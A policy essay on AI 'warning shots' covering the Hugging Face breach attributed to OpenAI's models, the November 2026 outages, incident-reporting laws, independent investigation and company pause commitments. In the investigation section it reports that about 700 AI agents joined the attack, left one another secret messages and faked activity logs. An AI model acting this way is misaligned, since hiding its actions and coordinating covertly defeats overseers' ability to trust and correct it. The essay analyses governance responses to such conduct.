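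President Trump opposed strict AI rules. On September 28, The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) reported that he was dismissing AI researchers' warnings as a "HOAX". The next day, he and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. He also issued an executive order that day directing federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", but Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged.

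The accord became more specific in December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before there are agreed standards to check against. A company that breaks a voluntary promise may lose public trust, but it doesn't automatically face a penalty.

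There is some evidence that the accord and OpenAI's admission are connected. The accord came ten weeks after the admission, and its safety teams and auditors are better suited to preventing failures like those inside OpenAI than to enforcing a ban on superintelligence. But the accord also came only a few weeks after Coxon's resignation and five weeks before the midterm elections. Companies may have signed it to discourage stricter laws, much as Californian lawmakers once passed a privacy law to keep a tougher measure off the ballot.

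Voters gave politicians only a weak reason to do more. In September's Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Yet Saad (2026) reports in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities before the midterms. A politician can ignore a large majority fairly safely if few of those people will change their vote over the issue.

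Public opinion was also dividing along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Politicians were less clearly divided by party. Republican governors in Florida and Utah were pursuing state rules despite Trump's position, The Week notes, and the attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI were also Republicans.

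### The November outages

In November, computer failures disrupted daily life far more than the Hugging Face breach had. A Microsoft outage cut off email for millions of people, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights nationwide, and customers of several large banks had trouble using their accounts. United Airlines delayed and cancelled flights after its own systems failed. The National Security Agency (NSA) lost its internal network for classified information.

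Officials first said that the outages were not a cyberattack and were not connected. On November 17, Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said he was 98% certain there had been no attack. He blamed "new technology" running on top of very old computer systems, according to *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026). He did not make clear how much of this new technology was AI. On the same day, a Fortune headline suggested that bank accounts and airline tickets were "under attack from rogue AI".

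A different explanation appeared the next day. Three people told the Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had privately blamed hurried repairs when speaking to members of Congress. AI models had found so many security flaws that organisations were installing repairs faster than their systems could cope with. Attackers have similar AI tools, so leaving a known flaw open is also dangerous. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October, compared with about 170 a year earlier.

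Even careful repairs can cause more failures when there are so many of them. If each repair independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking something important, the chance that at least one does is about 16% with 170 repairs and about 75% with 1,400. The chance for each repair may also rise, because staff have less time to test it.

This explanation is compatible with the official statement that the outages were not connected, because the banks and the NSA could each have rushed their repairs without sharing a fault or an attacker. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, said botched repairs were linked to the outages at the NSA and the banks. This is much better evidence for those two cases than for the outages at the FAA, Microsoft or United. Most of the organisations blamed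 failed upgrades, which had been breaking companies' systems long before AI could find flaws.

### How uncertainty about the cause shaped the reaction

People drew different lessons from the outages. Tangermann's headline said that AI had caused them. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, blamed how organisations used the tools, because the person approving a repair may not know which other systems it affects. Nathan Calvin, of the campaign group Encode, found the news partly reassuring because it meant the outages were not the result of an attack. Warner thought they showed that AI was moving faster than people could manage its consequences.

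Cliff Steinhauer, of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, saw the disruption as a stage that organisations have to go through. He compared it to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is a nuisance but better than a collapse. If he is right, the number of repairs will eventually fall as organisations run out of old flaws. That may take longer if AI companies keep releasing models that can find flaws earlier models missed.

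The outages, like Elmore's imagined hospital disaster, had competing explanations, but in November a plausible common explanation appeared within about a week. It involved overworked technicians and old computers, so it was less frightening than the rumours and gave people little reason to fear that AI would escape human control.

It also gave companies a reason to spend more on defence. Even before the outages, Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on repairing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos had exposed. Organisations could respond to the outages by testing repairs more carefully, perhaps with AI's help. Stanciuc also reports a new House bill prompted by how quickly AI finds flaws. Slowing the search for flaws could leave time to test repairs, but it wouldn't stop criminals who had their own models.

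### How do the two cases measure up?

The table shows how the two cases grade on four of the criteria for an effective warning shot. None of the grades is certain, and backlash is the hardest to judge.

| Criterion | Hugging Face breach | November outages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suddenness | Sudden for the public, though OpenAI's staff had seen signs since May | Sudden |
| Attribution | Clear, because OpenAI admitted responsibility | Disputed, and still unclear for some outages |
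| Backlash | Wide support for slowing AI, but much of it may have other causes | Little sign of a turn against AI itself |
| Available response | Monitoring and outside audits were practical, while a ban lacked support | Better testing, which doesn't limit AI development |

The breach was easier to attribute to AI, but the outages affected people more directly. Millions noticed when their email or bank stopped working, whereas most of them would never have known about the breach without the news. An event with both features would be a stronger test. For example, if an AI company admitted that its model had shut down the banks without being told to, politicians could not easily blame old computers.

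Some of the backlash against AI had little to do with either event. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) found that majorities held both views in October. People can oppose a data centre because of its noise or its demand for electricity. If enough of them succeed, they could slow AI development without being worried about rogue AI.

### Did the breach move policy, or only produce promises?

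Governments responded quickly by the standards of earlier disasters. Congress and the states were asking questions 13 days after OpenAI's admission, and the president had signed an accord within ten weeks. The nuclear conventions after Chernobyl and the oil pollution law after the *Exxon Valdez* spill took longer. Any response is notable because the breach killed nobody. Safety teams and auditors could also outlast public interest, as Downs observed of agencies created at the height of earlier alarms.

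But unlike the nuclear conventions and the oil law, the accord isn't binding. It came so soon partly because promises are quicker to make than laws. By early December no federal law limited how capable an AI system could be, OpenAI had released a more capable model, and banks were relying on AI to find their weaknesses. OpenAI was also using more AI to watch its AI, which may be sensible, since people can't read everything the models write, but doesn't slow development.

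Events so far fit Soares's prediction of quick fixes without a binding limit on AI development better than they fit the more hopeful predictions. His view would look weaker if Congress passed such a limit in 2027, or if the government made the accord's standards compulsory. Gwern's idea that people get used to incidents fits less well, because the Hugging Face breach attracted far more attention than earlier hacks by AI, which the public had largely ignored.

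The breach's clearest effect was on OpenAI, which paused valuable work and changed who could stop a dangerous test. It plausibly affected national policy too, but that effect is hard to separate from those of Coxon's resignation, the weapons report and an approaching election. The outages have not yet had a comparable effect, perhaps because the most credible account of them made AI seem too hasty in its inspections rather than threatening.

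## Can a useful response be prepared before the event?

The day after a serious AI incident, officials would want to know what caused it and what they could do about it. If nobody has prepared, the first answers will probably come from the company responsible. The public learned that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face because OpenAI announced it, and no American law clearly required it to.

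### What companies must report

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Each violation can cost a company up to $1 million, according to CalMatters (2025).

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets exact deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

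| Rule | What has happened | First report due within |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | A critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or injury | 24 hours |
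| California | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |

The deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so they don't help if it never looks. Anthropic, for example, did not discover its own models' break-ins until it searched its records.

California's definition is also narrow. Three of its four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury after a company loses control of a model, or a catastrophe with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the Hugging Face breach may not have qualified, mainly because it did so little damage.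 Mission Local reports that a state official told a hearing in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Laws in New York and Illinois use the same definition.

Arnold and Llerena object that a company must report an incident only if it already knows how dangerous the incident was, when reports are meant to help people find that out. They would make companies report anything unexpected that reveals dangerous abilities or failed safeguards, even if nobody was hurt. A company busy containing an incident could send a short notice first and the details later. A rule this broad could overwhelm a small state office with trivial reports, but missing a serious one seems worse. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

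The European five-day rule fits the breach better, but the Act mainly covers models on the European market, and one of the models involved was an unreleased OpenAI model. Reports under either law go to officials, not the public. California will publish only anonymised summaries, once a year from 2027, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*.

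### Who would investigate?

A company's report contains only the company's own account. OpenAI did let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face breach. They found that about 700 AI agents had joined the attack, and that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.

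The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) doesn't need a company's permission to ask such questions. It is an independent federal agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents in other kinds of transport, determines the probable cause and recommends changes, as NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* explains. Its investigators worked out why Uber's car hit Elaine Herzberg. The board doesn't write the safety rules for airlines, so it can criticise those rules without criticising itself.

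A similar board for AI would need the power to preserve evidence immediately, because an AI company can retrain a model or delete its logs within days. Investigators would need a copy of the model as it was at the time of the incident, and enough computing power to run it many times. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, they would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehavior at least once.

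An AI board could secure the records and tell the public what was still unknown, so people wouldn't have to rely on the company or on rumours. It could not name a cause the next day. The NTSB usually takes about a month to publish its first findings and a year or more to determine the cause. After the outages of November 2026, the board could have looked for a common cause across organisations that had each examined only their own failure.

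Knowing the cause of a disaster doesn't guarantee a remedy. In January 2025, a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board's final report made 50 recommendations (NTSB, 2026). Eighteen months after the crash, the board's chair was still pressing Congress to enact all of them (de Vries, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes*).

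### A drafted law or a promise to stop?

Most of the laws that followed past disasters fastest built on earlier work, and California had done some work on AI before the Hugging Face breach. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required leading AI companies to have yearly outside audits and a way to shut down their models. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, then wrote a weaker replacement, SB 53. He told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have covered the breach, and as its sponsor he has reason to think so. The earlier work was still useful, because California had a law to amend after the breach and outside audits reappeared in the White House accord.

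A drafted law binds nobody until lawmakers pass it, but a conditional commitment can take effect sooner and without a disaster. A company promises to stop if tests show its AI has reached a certain level of danger, and to stay stopped until it has adequate safeguards. The promise is supposed to turn gradual progress into a clear event that other people notice. Some evidence suggests that clear events help. In experiments by Rachit Dubey and his colleagues, people perceived a bigger impact from climate change when a chart showed whether a lake froze each winter than when it showed rising temperatures.

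A company can rewrite its own promise, but a law with a built-in trigger would be harder to escape, because lawmakers would decide beforehand what an agency may do when a company meets the trigger condition. California's DMV already had such a power over self-driving cars, so it could quickly bar Waymo from freeways. No American agency issues a comparable permit to developers of general-purpose AI models, so none has one to withdraw.

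### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar ones. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. On February 24, 2026, it replaced the policy with a version that no longer included a promise to pause.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, it had found the danger thresholds much less clear than it expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were too slow to finish before a more powerful model was out. Second, Anthropic said the American government had turned its attention to growth and competition. Third, it said some future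 safeguards would be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Simple arithmetic supports part of this argument. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for six months. If the rival carries on, it reaches the same dangerous capability three months after the company would have, so the six-month pause delays the danger by only three months. If the company was already behind its rival, the pause doesn't delay the danger at all.

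The calculation leaves out how a pause would affect everyone else. Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, argue that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the risks were serious, and might have pushed others to act. A company that announces an unacceptable risk and carries on will not get the same reaction. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use the change in Anthropic's policy as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

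The old promise was weaker than it looked. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. The policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit crossing a threshold, because that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund therefore came to see the new version more favourably. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It now publishes safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally, but it mostly judges its own progress.

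Anthropic was better off being honest about a promise it was unlikely to keep than pretending, but it now has less of a response prepared for an incident. It could still choose to pause, as OpenAI did after the breach, but no promise now requires it to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he would support much stronger regulation if there were stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. His statement would be more useful if he said what evidence would be enough.

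### What AI companies are rehearsing

AI executives expect a public revolt if their technology causes a disaster. In March, several of them privately told Axios that they feared a movement to ban AI could emerge before the 2028 election (*AI CEOs are scaring America*, 2026). By October, top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through what might happen after a catastrophe (Curi, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, 2026). They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, electricity or water.

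Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI said its exercises cover a range of possible scenarios, which are "not treated as inevitable", and Anthropic declined to comment. Companies in many industries plan for disasters, and it would be more worrying if AI companies didn't. But in August, OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team, which had assessed catastrophic risks from its models. This came soon after the breach, but The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* says the timing doesn't prove a connection.

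The companies' planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Curi reports that executives saw no chance of regulation passing at the time, but wanted to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a catastrophe. This strategy makes sense under Kingdon's theory of policy windows. The executives assumed Democrats would gain power in the midterms and try to shut down AI quickly, but would find it hard because the economy depends on AI investment and anyone can already download many models.

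Congress needs technical advice, and the AI companies know their models best, but they also have an interest in which remedies seem practical. When OpenAI and Anthropic briefed a House committee on their hacking-capable models in April, its chairman, Andrew Garbarino, spoke about using AI for defence and protecting American AI development from China, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Politicians who have heard mostly about these aims may think of them first after an attack. The companies can also propose sweeping rules they don't expect to pass and later say they warned everyone, as Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) points out.

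### What campaigners could have ready

Writers on AI safety give campaigners similar advice. Before an incident, campaigners should draft measures, build alliances and get to know officials. They should also explain the larger danger early because, as Elmore argues, people can't recognise a warning they don't understand. For the first 72 hours, they should plan who will explain the event to the public, who will brief politicians and what to ask for. They should also prepare answers to the bad ideas they expect from others.

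People rush to respond because they believe the first plausible explanation tends to stick. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar found that television viewers were more likely to blame individuals when the news presented a problem as a single case, and to blame society or government when it presented a general condition. His finding doesn't show that explanations are settled within three days. The main explanation for the November 2026 outages, for example, emerged only after about a week.

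A prepared message can also be wrong. If campaigners decide in advance that the next incident will show that AI is out of control, they may say so even when the cause was ordinary carelessness. People will then trust them less when something worse happens. Campaigners would be safer preparing different proposals for different causes, such as monitoring of internal tests if a model escapes, and tighter limits on access to dangerous abilities if a criminal misuses a model. They could also write down beforehand which events would strengthen their case and which would weaken it. An independent investigator would also help, because both companies and campaigners will have an explanation ready before anyone knows the facts.

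### How a response can go wrong

A warning can make people build a dangerous technology faster. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It hurt nobody, but a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to America. Within a year Congress had created NASA and passed a law to spend heavily on education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had roughly tripled. Politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, although the United States turned out to have more long-range missiles.

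Americans saw Sputnik as a display of a rival's strength, not as an accident. They could see an AI incident the same way if it seemed to show what China could do. Some people would consider a race the right response, because falling behind a hostile country is dangerous too, and a country with a long lead can slow down more safely. Much of the money spent after Sputnik also went to science and education that were useful in their own right. But a rival can speed up too, and then neither country has a long enough lead to be careful.

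Lawmakers may also write rules that would have prevented only the last accident. After the September 11 attacks, airlines fitted locked, reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock out his captain and crashed the plane, killing all 150 people on board. The doors may still have prevented more deaths than they contributed to, and it would be foolish to leave a known weakness open because the next attack might be different. With AI, a narrow fix is reasonable as long as nobody mistakes it for protection against other failures.

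Emergency powers are faster than new laws. After Anthropic said in April 2026 that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release publicly, the Commerce Department used an export control ban to make the company withdraw Mythos and its public version, Fable. The local television station KQ2 reports that the government did this because it had no system for overseeing AI. The ban worked, at least briefly, and emergency powers could be the right tool if a model posed an immediate danger. But companies can't plan around improvised orders. In August Senator Kirsten Gillibrand complained of "constantly changing dictates" and said the administration's approach was pushing people towards Chinese AI, according to Fortune (2026). Emergency powers can also last far longer than the emergency. More than 20 years after September 11, presidents were still relying on the military authorisation that Congress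 passed days after the attacks. A law written before an emergency could allow a temporary shutdown but set an end date and require a court or Congress to review the shutdown.

The most likely response to an AI cyberattack is to use more AI for defence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies have already called for more government investment in protecting hospitals and water systems from such attacks. The campaign group Public Citizen called this hypocritical in *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, saying the industry is fighting safeguards at the same time. The companies would profit, but they may also be right that better defence is needed. Even if every company stopped making new models, criminals could keep using the ones they had downloaded, so hospitals would still need protection.

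Better defences wouldn't stop an AI that its own developer can't control, but a government could buy them and also restrict dangerous development. The risk is that it buys the defences, as companies want it to, and then considers the problem solved.

### Does preparing for a disaster waste time?

Some critics think talk of future catastrophes already distracts from harm that AI is doing now. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, says the real danger is present job losses, surveillance and concentrated power, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026). Some people who fear superintelligence also object to waiting for a warning, because they think the existing evidence justifies a halt and that a suitable warning may never come.

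The value of preparing depends partly on how likely a useful event is. Suppose a year of campaigning would raise a bill's chance of passing now by one percentage point, while a year of preparation would raise its chance of passing after a suitable crisis by five points. Preparing is the better choice only if the chance of such a crisis is above 20%. The crisis would have to be bad enough to make politicians act, clearly connected to the danger the bill addresses, and early enough for the bill to help. A crisis that meets all three conditions is much less likely than some major AI incident.

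Most of the work serves both purposes. A reporting law can reveal present harms, and an investigator could study deaths linked to chatbots as well as escaped models. SB 1047 was an attempt to act on the evidence available in 2024. It failed, but it left California with a draft and people who understood it. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt now, but they also write in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It that future warnings will help much more if people start preparing beforehand.

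The objection is stronger against work that is useful only after a disaster, such as rehearsing press statements. A few people can do that in a few weeks. Such work becomes harmful if politicians or campaigners use a plan for the next crisis as a reason to delay rules that could pass today. Senators, for example, could make companies report the kind of breach that has already happened without waiting for another one.
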